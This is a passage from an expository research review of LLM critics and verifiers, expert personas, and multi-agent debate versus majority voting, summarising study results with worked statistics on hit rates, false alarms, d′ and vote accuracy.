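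In another of Dong's experiments, rewording the prompt made the auditor better at telling faulty steps from sound ones. The auditor had to check single steps of scientific programs, but its prompt opened with the whole research problem, and it sometimes objected that a step did not solve the whole problem. The new prompt identified the step as the thing to check. The table compares these changes, with d′ calculated from the published rates. Its second row assumes that the added sentence changed the rates for eight readings.

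| Change to the prompt | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 must also explain and fix (Jin and Chen) | 93.4% → 94.6% | 58.5% → 62.3% | 1.29 → 1.29 |
| Auditor must look beyond the visible tests (Dong) | 30.0% → 60.9% | 16.0% → 36.7% | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Auditor learns which step to check (Dong) | 87.7% → 72.8% | 68.7% → 36.0% | 0.67 → 0.97 |

The request to explain and fix did not change Claude's discrimination. The sentence about the visible tests may have improved the auditor's discrimination a little, but a lower threshold alone would have produced about 25 of the 31 extra points. Naming the step reduced hits but raised d′ the most, because it removed a reason for mistaken objections. This evidence suggests that telling a critic exactly what it is checking helps more than telling it to be tougher.

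Strict prompts affect proof checkers in much the same way. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on competition proofs that experts had graded. With a strict step-by-step prompt, most of the models caught nearly all the flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones. The prompt reduced balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on correct and flawed proofs, by as much as 27.3% for GPT-5.2.

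The researchers then had a program search for prompts that exposed specific errors. With the harshest prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", the open model GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs. Another prompt used the model's tendency to fill in gaps without saying so, by telling it to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. Together, the twelve prompts exposed nearly all the errors, but individual prompts led the model to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

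Naik and colleagues made a more useful checker by using eight different prompts across twelve calls and accepting a proof only if at least eight calls approved it. This reduced both missed errors and false alarms, which changing the threshold alone cannot do. Balanced accuracy improved by up to 9.1%. Part of the gain may have come from asking twelve times, since five of the calls used the same general prompt.

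A critic's threshold for reporting a fault can also shift without any instruction to be strict or lenient. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation came with an account, at one of four levels of detail, of how another system had supposedly verified it. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level. But as the account became more detailed, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model, while the rates for two Claude Opus models barely changed. Most of the false alarms occurred when the reviews weren't labeled with the restaurant they described, and adding that label reduced them sharply.

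Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found a shift in the other direction. Three models checked solutions to maths problems after a conversation in which they had already checked and repaired a different solution. Compared with an unrelated conversation of the same length, this lowered their false-alarm rates by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The threshold moved every time, but d′ did not detectably change. A critic tested on isolated examples could therefore have a quite different false-alarm rate when it works through a long list.

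### Correct flags for the wrong reason

A critic scores a hit in these calculations whenever it rejects faulty work, even if it names the wrong fault. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy programs in Jin and Chen's first set of tasks, its explanation matched the recorded symptom, such as a wrong output, 98% of the time but matched the type of bug only 59% of the time. An agent using that explanation to repair the program may change the wrong thing.

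The count of false alarms can be misleading too, because a critic sometimes finds a real fault in work that the researchers thought was sound. Dong had the auditor check 74 scientific results that were supposed to be correct, and it flagged 12. Reading each flag showed that 8 were right, including one about a unit label that contradicted the program's documentation. On the ordinary programming tasks, the main auditors never flagged 57 faults. Two models rated 44 of these as behaviour that the task description did not settle, so the auditors may have missed them because nobody had told them what the program should do.

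Most false alarms on maths solutions seem to be genuine mistakes, however. Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked 50 by hand, and 82% were simply wrong.

A critic's severity labels and confidence are also weak guides to which of its objections are good. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), in which one model reviewed another's work, found that reviewers labelled 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false positives. In some of the false positives, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist, perhaps because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) compared an advocate and a sceptic that argued over student essays. The probabilities that the model assigned to its own words were only a weak guide to how well another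 model rated the sceptic's argument. The best correlation was about 0.2, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 for the advocate.

### What training adds

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early attempt to train a critic instead of only prompting one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could much more easily tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings, and then used that model to train a critic based on GPT-4.

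Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each piece of code. The models also reported more nonexistent bugs and more trivial problems. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and adding a bonus for length when choosing among them. A larger bonus gave more thorough critiques with more nonexistent problems. The researchers did not know which balance would be best in practice.

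Training improved CriticGPT on both sides of this trade-off. It caught more of the known bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and a larger share of its claims were true. People who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. But the main test sets contained only code with known bugs, so they measured how often the critic invented bugs in faulty code, not how often it would do so in clean code.

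Later work suggests that training improves some parts of a critic's judgement but not others. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a proof-judging model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct verdicts. The model's performance improved, but the paper suggests that it had mostly learned a better threshold and how to spot missing justifications, not better mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, reports that specialised models are more accurate than general ones but reject valid answers in unfamiliar forms. One trained scoring model wrongly accepted 2.0% of corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. On a different test, a general model wrongly accepted 33.6% and wrongly rejected 16.2%.

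Training can't make up for a weak model either. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found 1.1% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 1.7% in the machine-learning papers. GPT-5.5, given a one-sentence request for a referee report, found 60.5% and 63.9%. The gap reflects the models' age and size more than their training. OpenReviewer had also learned to write like a human referee, who may seldom check every equation.

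### Critics that run code and open the sources

Zubeldia and colleagues also compared critics with and without tools. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 detailed instructions for checking a paper and ran it either as a single call or as an agent that could run programs and download papers. In astrophysics papers, the agent found 91.1% of the numerical errors and 71.4% of the mathematical ones, compared with 79.1% and 55.0% for the single call. In machine learning papers, which contained fewer calculations, tools made no clear difference.

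When the same agent had access to tools but only the one-sentence request for a referee report, it ran no code and found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors, against 61.0% with the detailed instructions. The detailed instructions also lowered its rate of false flags. The short request assigned a role ("Write as if you were a journal referee"), whereas the detailed instructions described a procedure, and only the procedure led the agent to check anything.

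Even with detailed instructions, the agent never opened a cited paper. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, must retrieve the source before it judges a citation. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. The agent did slightly better in machine learning, finding 60.0% of the errors to Skepthical's 53.3%, probably because the models had already learned enough of that literature in training to spot many false attributions.

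Fewer than 5% of Skepthical's flags on the unaltered papers were false. d′ can't be calculated from that figure, because it requires the share of sound statements that the critic flags. The share of flags that are false can also rise when a critic makes fewer false flags. With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 made 9 false flags on the machine-learning papers instead of 12, but the share rose because its total flags fell from 131 to 69. The researchers also used Skepthical's mathematics module to decide which mathematical flags were false, which may have favoured their system. Skepthical drew on models from three companies, so its lead does not come from the checking procedure alone.

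Running code can reduce false alarms much more than rewording a prompt. Jin and Chen took each program that a model had rejected and ran it alongside the model's proposed fix. If both passed the tests and behaved identically, they treated the fix as unnecessary and accepted the program. On one set of tasks, this cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's false alarms from 46.0% to 8.7%, while hits fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. Its d′ rose from about 2.2 to 3.2. A real project should expect a smaller gain, because Jin and Chen used the benchmark's own tests, which are close to an answer key.

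A fixed check can find only the errors its rules cover. In Dong's study of scientific results, a program compared every number in a report with the file and passage cited as its source. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their sources and raised no false alarms. But it missed all 25 results that were wrong in the same way in the report, the results file and the log. The model auditor flagged 23 of those, usually by working out the result from the code, and 21 of its explanations were sound.

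The two kinds of check also complemented each other on tables of scientific data. A program written from the tables' documentation caught 92 of 140 faulty tables, the model caught 65, and together they caught 112. The model added 4 false alarms on 140 clean tables. It was good at noticing physically implausible values, such as a radius of 1.6 picometres, but it found none of the tables with duplicated rows, which a program can find instantly.

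Proofs often can't be checked by running something, but a critic can still be required to support its objections. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a checker that must confirm a flaw before reporting it. The checker found the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones, though the exact rates are uncertain with only 21 proofs. Simpler checkers repeatedly accepted some of the invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics could agree with an answer, and they endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. When the verdict was correct, the critic had nearly always worked through the problem again and shown its work.

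Adding more critics is a poor substitute for testing the claim. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a supposed security flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. More than 80 agents, including some told to refute the claim, all agreed that the flaw was real. A single test on the software showed that the flaw did not exist.

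## Do expert and varied personas add knowledge or independence?

Telling a model that it is a cardiologist gives it no new facts about the heart, but might prompt it to use knowledge it would otherwise leave out. Varied personas might also lead agents to make different mistakes, so that they catch more of them by voting or discussing, even though no agent is more accurate on its own.

### Expert labels on factual questions

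Personas change what models write. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and compared the results with those from 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". The results varied more across personas than across rewordings for every model and every set of questions.

More variation could make answers better or worse. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested open models from four families on 2,410 multiple-choice exam questions in 26 subjects. The 162 roles were 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as friend or mother. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others to the person it was addressing ("You are talking to a lawyer"). The control prompt contained only the question.

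No role did significantly better than asking the question without a role, and some did worse. Two of the Qwen models were insensitive to all 162 roles. Roles from the same field as the question beat roles from other fields, but only by about 0.4 percentage points. Telling the model who it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was, which would be surprising if the benefit came from playing an expert.

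Choosing the best of the 162 roles separately for each question would have raised accuracy considerably. But this is weak evidence that the roles help, because with 162 tries at a four-option question, one will often be right by luck. When Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best role without the answer key, most of their methods did barely better than picking a role at random.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports slightly more favourable results: expert personas often helped or made no difference, and occasionally did harm. But irrelevant attributes, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered accuracy, even in the largest models. If mentioning a colour can change a score, a small gain from the word "expert" is weak evidence that the label brought out any expertise.

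### Medical personas and the threshold for an emergency

Larger effects appear in medicine, in both directions. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five clinical models whether each patient should stay at home, get routine care or get emergency care. The cases were records of 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or ministroke, and 201 descriptions of more routine complaints. The prompts differed only in an opening sentence, which told the model it was an emergency physician, an emergency nurse or a helpful assistant, and which a fourth version left out.

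The two emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 points in the emergency cases, but often lowered it by about 10 points in the routine cases. They also made the models more likely to recommend emergency care, by 21 percentage points in one model.

That readiness alone could produce both results. Suppose a label changes 20 of every 100 answers from "routine care" to "emergency care", regardless of the patient. If 90% of those 20 patients need emergency care, 18 of the changes are right and 2 are wrong, so accuracy rises by 16 points. If only 10% need it, accuracy falls by 16 points. The label would then act like a prompt that makes a critic stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

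Accuracy alone can't rule out that the models also became better at judging patients, but better judgement should have helped with the routine cases too. The experiment did not include a family-doctor persona, which might have moved the answers the other way.

Adding an adjective to the persona did not reliably control this threshold. The largest HuatuoGPT model chose emergency care more often as a "cautious" physician (72%) than as a "bold" one (69%), while MedGemma chose it less often as a "cautious" physician (85%) than as a "bold" one (87%).

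The medical personas did make answers look better to doctors. Three clinicians, who were also authors of the paper, compared pairs of answers to patients' questions without knowing which persona had produced them. When they felt at least 50% confident, they preferred the medical persona's answer on safety 77.5% of the time. But they reported low confidence in 95.9% of their responses about the reasoning behind the triage decisions. In panels with a judge, an agent that sounds like a physician may therefore win more arguments than its accuracy warrants.

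### Microsoft's panel of simulated physicians

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests a much more elaborate use of medical roles, Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with a few sentences about the patient. The system then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate model with access to the case file provides only the findings requested. When the system gives its final diagnosis, another model compares it with the published one.

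A single language model plays all five members of the panel:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between those conditions.
- Dr. Challenger acts as devil's advocate, pointing out contrary evidence and proposing tests that could refute the leading diagnosis.
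- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would be as informative.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The table shows the main results with OpenAI's o3 model.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a minimal prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
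| Several panels, then a final panel | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Twenty-one practising physicians averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases. They were all generalists, and the researchers barred them from using search engines and other outside resources. Their score is therefore little help in judging what the roles contribute, and the relevant comparison is between o3 with and without the panel. With no budget limit, the panel scored 3.3 points higher than o3 alone, a difference of about 10 of the 304 cases that was not statistically significant. Most other models gained more from the panel, and the average gain was 11 points.

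Even those gains can't be credited to the roles, because the panel differed from the baseline in several ways. The baseline's minimal prompt told the model to order tests and ask questions until it could make a diagnosis. The panel's instructions covered costs, ranked hypotheses and evidence against the leading diagnosis, none of which the minimal prompt mentioned. The panel also deliberated before each step, which presumably took more computation. The 85.5% result also relied on several attempts at every case.

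Nori and colleagues reviewed cases where the two systems disagreed and concluded that the panel more often sought evidence against its first idea. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. In the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a toxin in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient confirmed it, and the total cost was $795. A single agent might have done the same if its prompt had told it to list alternatives and question the patient before ordering tests.

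None of the five doctors is a medical specialist, either. Their roles are steps in making a diagnosis, so MAI-DxO is better evidence for a good procedure than for expert labels. To isolate the effect of the roles, an experiment would have to compare them with a single agent given the same instructions, written as a plain checklist, with the same amount of computation and number of attempts.

### The five questions behind ChatEval's result

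The usual evidence that a panel needs varied personas is *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Its agents read two chatbots' answers to an open-ended question, such as how to deal with stress, and decided which was better or whether they were equally good. A verdict counted as accurate if it matched the majority view of three human annotators. With GPT-3.5, a single agent and a pair with identical roles were each accurate 53.8% of the time, while a pair with different roles was accurate 60% of the time. *ChatEval* concludes that diverse roles are essential.

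These scores are 43, 43 and 48 matching verdicts out of 80, so the whole case for varied roles is a difference of five questions. In the most favourable reading, the varied panel got right every question that the identical panel did, plus five more. If the roles made no difference, a 5–0 split in either direction would still occur about 6% of the time. If the panels instead differed on 15 questions and the varied one got 10 of them right, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

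Other differences in the same experiment are just as small. GPT-4 scored 61.3% with one agent and 63.8% with a varied panel, a difference of two questions. GPT-3.5 scored 60% when three agents with varied roles spoke in turn and 55% when they spoke simultaneously, so whether the agents took turns mattered nearly as much as the roles.

The panel with identical roles was also a weak baseline because Chan and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their word choice, to zero. Two agents with the same model, the same role and no randomness are unlikely to disagree. Different personas made their prompts differ, but random sampling would also have produced different answers. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests on small models, a vote over random samples did better than a debate between contrasting personas.

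"Accuracy" here also means agreement with people's preferences, and individual annotators agreed with the annotator majority only 68.8% to 76.3% of the time. A varied panel might match those preferences more closely without being better at recognising what is true.

### What a vote gains when agents share mistakes

Independence is worth having because of how majority votes work. Suppose that three agents are each right with probability p and that their errors are unrelated. The vote is right if all three agents are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

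p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. A majority vote of three agents that are each right 70% of the time is therefore right 78.4% of the time, although none of them has learned anything from the others.

Now suppose that on a share r of the questions the three agents are always right or wrong together, and that their errors are unrelated on the rest. In this simple mixture, r is also the error correlation between any two of them. The vote is then right with probability

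rp + (1 − r)[p³ + 3p²(1 − p)]

In Ji's fact-checking panel, the errors of the sceptic, advocate and domain expert had an average correlation (r) of 0.67. With p still at 0.7, the vote's accuracy is 0.469 + 0.259 = 0.728. The vote now adds 2.8 points instead of 8.4, so the shared mistakes have removed two thirds of the benefit.

Real panels may do better or worse than this, because the correlation between pairs does not determine how often a majority is wrong. With the same two figures, the vote could be right about 77% of the time if every split decision had one agent wrong and two right. If every split had two agents wrong and one right, the vote would be right only about 63% of the time, less often than a single agent. So a persona that makes an agent disagree more often is not enough, because the agent also has to be right when the others are wrong, and a second agent has to join it for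 the vote to change.

Independence can lower accuracy when agents are usually wrong. If each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three independent agents is right only 35.2% of the time.

A model seems to make most of the same mistakes whichever persona it is given. Zheng and colleagues recorded each model's accuracy on every question under each of the 162 roles. For the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, these results were nearly identical across roles. Some of that similarity is unavoidable, since models answer easy questions correctly in any role. Still, a panel of such personas would often repeat one model's answer rather than provide independent votes.

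### Different models instead of different personas

Running the agents on different models should do more than giving them different personas, because the models differ in their training as well as their instructions. To measure how different models are, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

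| Public leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong about the same question, so they are not error correlations and can't replace r in the formula. Exam writers also choose wrong options that look plausible, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they chose at random.

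Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more than others. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across different companies and architectures. A designer who picks the best available models from different companies may therefore get less independence than expected. Shared errors also affect judging, because a model that makes the same mistake as the agent it is judging will mark the mistake as correct.

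Another disadvantage of a panel of different models is that its members are seldom equally good. If one agent is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, a majority vote is right 86.8% of the time even if their errors are unrelated, so it would be better to ask the best agent alone. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested all 4,060 possible trios of 30 models on 356 exam questions from MMLU-Pro. In every trio, the other members could answer some questions that the best member got wrong, but a majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of trios.

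That comparison is slightly biased against voting, because nobody knows in advance which member will be best. When Kim used half of the questions to identify the best member and the other half to test the trio, the vote beat that member in 18.7% of cases. Trios whose members shared more errors gained less from voting, even after he allowed for the members' accuracy, but this relationship was modest.

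A model that reads all the answers and writes its own can use them better than a vote can, at least if the answers are good. In a second paper, *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), Donghwan Kim separated the benefit of seeing different answers from the benefit of seeing any answer at all. A model called Luna answered 200 questions from FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts, under four conditions. Kim ran the experiment twice, first with candidate answers from three weaker models and then with answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5, which also had much more room to reason.

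| What Luna saw besides the question | Right, weaker candidates | Right, stronger candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One candidate answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| The same answer three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Answers from three models | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The stronger panel raised Luna's score by 15.5 points. A single answer from one of its members accounted for 8.8 of those points, so more than half of the gain came from consulting a better source. Adding the other two models' answers raised the score by another 6.7 points, but repeating the first answer instead raised it by 3.3. The gain from diversity is therefore 6.7 points compared with a single answer, or 3.4 compared with a repeated one. With the weaker candidates, Luna scored lower after seeing three different answers than after seeing none.

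Some evidence also supports varying the question instead of the model. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had older GPT and Llama models answer yes/no questions, either by a vote among three models or by a vote over one model's answers to three interpretations of the question. Relative to the best single member of each vote, the votes over interpretations generally did better. This could help with ambiguous questions, which made up a third of a sample the researchers examined. But on two of the three question sets, GPT-4 scored 80.4% and 74.9% by answering the original question, higher than any vote of either kind.

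### Matching models to roles

If models have different strengths, each might do best in a particular role. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with Meta-Debate, a procedure that assigns roles separately for each question. Every model first writes a trial response for every role. All the models then score these responses from 1 to 5 against criteria for the role, and the model with the highest average score gets that role.

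The researchers applied this to two debate systems, using Claude 3.5, Nova Premier and Pixtral Large. One is the 2023 design with an affirmative side, a negative side and a judge. The other gives its agents different reasoning methods, such as working step by step, starting from a general principle or writing a program. The table shows the results on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions.

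| Who fills the roles | Opposing sides | Different reasoning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model in every role | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| Random assignment, three versions | 50.7–55.6% | 53.6–60.3% |
| Meta-Debate | 59.2% | 66.3% |

Mixing the models at random made little difference on average, while Meta-Debate beat the best single model by 22 questions in one system and 33 in the other. These sizeable gains may not come from matching models' talents to roles, because one criterion for the affirmative role was whether the response "arrives at the right answer". The procedure compares three attempts and picks the one the models think is correct, which would probably raise accuracy even without a debate.

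The criteria for the negative role reward playing it well. In one example, a model assigned to oppose a wrong answer endorsed it and scored 2, while another that found the error scored 5. A reviewer that rewards opposition for its own sake would also score the opposing model higher when the affirmative answer was right, so the benefit depends on reviewers that can recognise a sound objection.

With three models and three roles, Meta-Debate needs nine trial responses and nine reviews before the debate begins. A useful control would skip the debate and submit the answer from the highest-scoring trial response. If that did as well as the full method, the improvement would be due to the selection rather than the roles.

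The results with Claude in every role also suggest that differences in method can help. On GPQA, Claude scored 44.4% alone, 54.2% when it argued opposing sides and 58.9% when it used different reasoning methods. An agent that writes a program does something the other agents don't, which may not be true of an agent that only has a new job title. But on a set of visual maths problems, Claude did better when it argued opposing sides (38.4%) than when it used different methods (33.7%).

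### Several perspectives inside one model

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, may produce varied perspectives without assigned personas. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared the working of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with that of related models not trained to reason this way, on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models asked and answered their own questions much more often. They also switched approach and reconciled conflicting ideas more often. These differences remained after accounting for the length of the working.

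Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each model's reasoning and divided it into "perspectives", each with a personality and an area of expertise. It found seven in DeepSeek-R1's attempt to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." One came up with alternatives, and another objected when a suggestion added an idea missing from the original. To check the method, the researchers had Gemini estimate the number of speakers in transcripts of human debates with the names removed. Its estimates correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. This shows that Gemini can separate voices where they exist, but it doesn't show that a single model's reasoning contains several.

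The more direct evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity. The researchers searched a small version of DeepSeek-R1 for patterns of activity associated with conversation and chose one that occurs with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They then tested the model on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

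Strengthening the pattern made the model's working more conversational, but it also led the model to check its results almost six more times per puzzle. Checking is useful in these puzzles because the model can immediately compare its result with the target. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits explain only part of the gain, but their statistical analysis can't fully separate these habits from the conversational style. A remark like "wait, that can't be right" counts as both a conflict of perspectives and a step towards checking.

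They also trained small models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly, then rewarded the models for right answers to the puzzles. After 40 steps of reward training, a Qwen model trained on dialogues scored about 38%, compared with 28% for one trained on monologues. For a Llama model after 150 steps, the scores were 40% and 18%. The dialogue format helped these models learn faster. But a Qwen model that skipped the first stage eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, and it developed much of the same questioning and disagreement during reward training.

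That model's objections arose because they helped it reach right answers, without anyone assigning it a sceptic or expert role. Each new "voice" had access to all the earlier working. This supports the idea that considering alternatives improves reasoning, but the voices share one model's knowledge and lack the independence that a vote requires. Designers also have reason to expect less from assigning a sceptic role to a reasoning model, which may already have raised the obvious objections before it answers.

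## Do role-based systems beat asking one model several times?

A panel may beat a single agent just because it calls the model more often. A fair test therefore gives the same model the same number of calls without the roles. Most of the published gains from debate shrink or disappear in such a test.

### What counts as the same budget

Researchers can compare debate with voting by matching the number of answers, the amount of text the models write, or all the text they read and write. The choice matters because debaters reread one another's answers in every round. When Ferreira and colleagues allowed nine answers for each method, the models wrote about the same amount in both, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. Matching the number of answers therefore still lets debate use more tokens. The difference in price is usually smaller, because providers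 tend to charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) counts both reading and reasoning tokens toward a single limit. Under that limit, self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was widest at low limits and nearly disappeared at high ones.

Technical faults can also change the result of the comparison. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debate transcripts exceeded the models' context windows, which limit how much text a model can take in. Fixing this brought debate from 1.8 points behind voting to level with it. Choi and colleagues found a fault that favoured debate. When they used an earlier study's program to extract the final answers to school maths problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told agents to put the answer in a fixed format,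 debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

### The vote inside the debate

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. They took a vote on five agents' first answers, and had other groups of five discuss the questions before voting. The table shows average accuracy across seven question sets when every agent could read all the others' answers.

| Procedure | Answers written | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
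|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote, no discussion | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds, then a vote | 20 | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds, then a vote | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote won using a third as many answers as the shortest debate. For Qwen, its lead comes entirely from one set of 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads by about 2.5 points when the arithmetic questions are excluded. So discussion made these small models less accurate on arithmetic. On the other sets, it made little difference for Qwen and slightly lowered Llama's accuracy.

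Choi and colleagues also tested personas with the Qwen model. For school maths, the personas were an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. A vote among them scored 93.7%, about the same as a vote without personas, while their best debate scored 89.0%.

Personas did better on 272 medical questions, where the panel included a doctor and a psychologist. A vote with personas got 82.4% right, a vote without them got 79.4%, and two rounds of debate between the personas got 84.2%. This is the paper's most encouraging result for roles, but debate beat the persona vote by only five questions and used three times as many answers.

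### Why talking may not help on average

*Debate or Vote* also offers a mathematical argument for why discussion adds so little. Suppose that an agent divides a total weight A among the possible answers and gives weight a to the right one. It states the right answer with probability p = a/A. It then reads n answers, including its own, of which k are right, and adds one unit of weight to an answer each time it appears. Its new probability of being right is

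(a + k) / (A + n)

If the other agents are just as likely to be right, k will average np. Since a = pA, the new probability averages

(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p

which is where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. For example, an agent with weights of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one starts at 60%. In a group of five, it will read three right answers on average, which leaves it at 9/15, or 60%. In a lucky debate it reads five right answers and rises to 73%, and in an unlucky one it reads none and falls to 40%.

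A vote does raise accuracy in this model. Five independent agents at 60% produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. One round of discussion before the vote lowers this slightly, to 67.5%. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five have now read the same answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together and the vote corrects fewer errors.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. It also assumes that each agent's neighbours are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent is, which holds when identical agents all read one another. Different personas would break the second assumption for a single agent, but the group's pooled belief still doesn't drift towards the truth if everyone reads everyone and the agents hold their beliefs with equal weight. To improve on average, a group needs something that makes right answers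 more persuasive than wrong ones, such as a critic that can recognise mistakes, or a calculation, test or document that settles the question. An agent that only argues harder doesn't help, because it can argue just as hard for a wrong answer.

To show how much such a bias could add, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers. Over five rounds, this raised Qwen's average to 82.9%, six points above the plain vote. Without the key, they had agents stick to or copy the majority answer, which brought the debate up to about 76%, no better than the vote.

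Real agents fit the theory only roughly. Hao and colleagues' agents were somewhat more likely to move towards right answers than wrong ones, which should improve accuracy. But on the arithmetic questions, single Qwen agents were right 81.4% of the time, while the debaters averaged 54.0% in the first recorded round of debate. On formal logic, the debaters' average fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. The theory explains why a debate need not improve on a vote, but it doesn't explain why a debate sometimes does much worse than one.

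### When more rounds stop helping

Discussion seems to help at the start, if it helps at all. Ferreira and colleagues varied the length of debates among ten teams of different models. Accuracy was 84.6% after the first round, in which agents answered alone, and 87.2% after the second, in which they had seen one another's answers. It then stayed flat through the fifth round and declined on commonsense questions. Agents changed more wrong answers to right ones than right answers to wrong ones, so the exchange was useful, but no more useful than a vote with the same number of answers.

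Expert personas do not seem to make long discussions more useful. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues had a program write three expert personas for each question and made the agents talk for one to ten rounds before voting. On yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, accuracy fell slightly as the number of rounds increased, apart from an abrupt rise at the tenth. With the number of rounds fixed at three, accuracy rose slightly as agents were added. One would expect this if the benefit comes mostly from the vote, because a larger group provides more answers to count.

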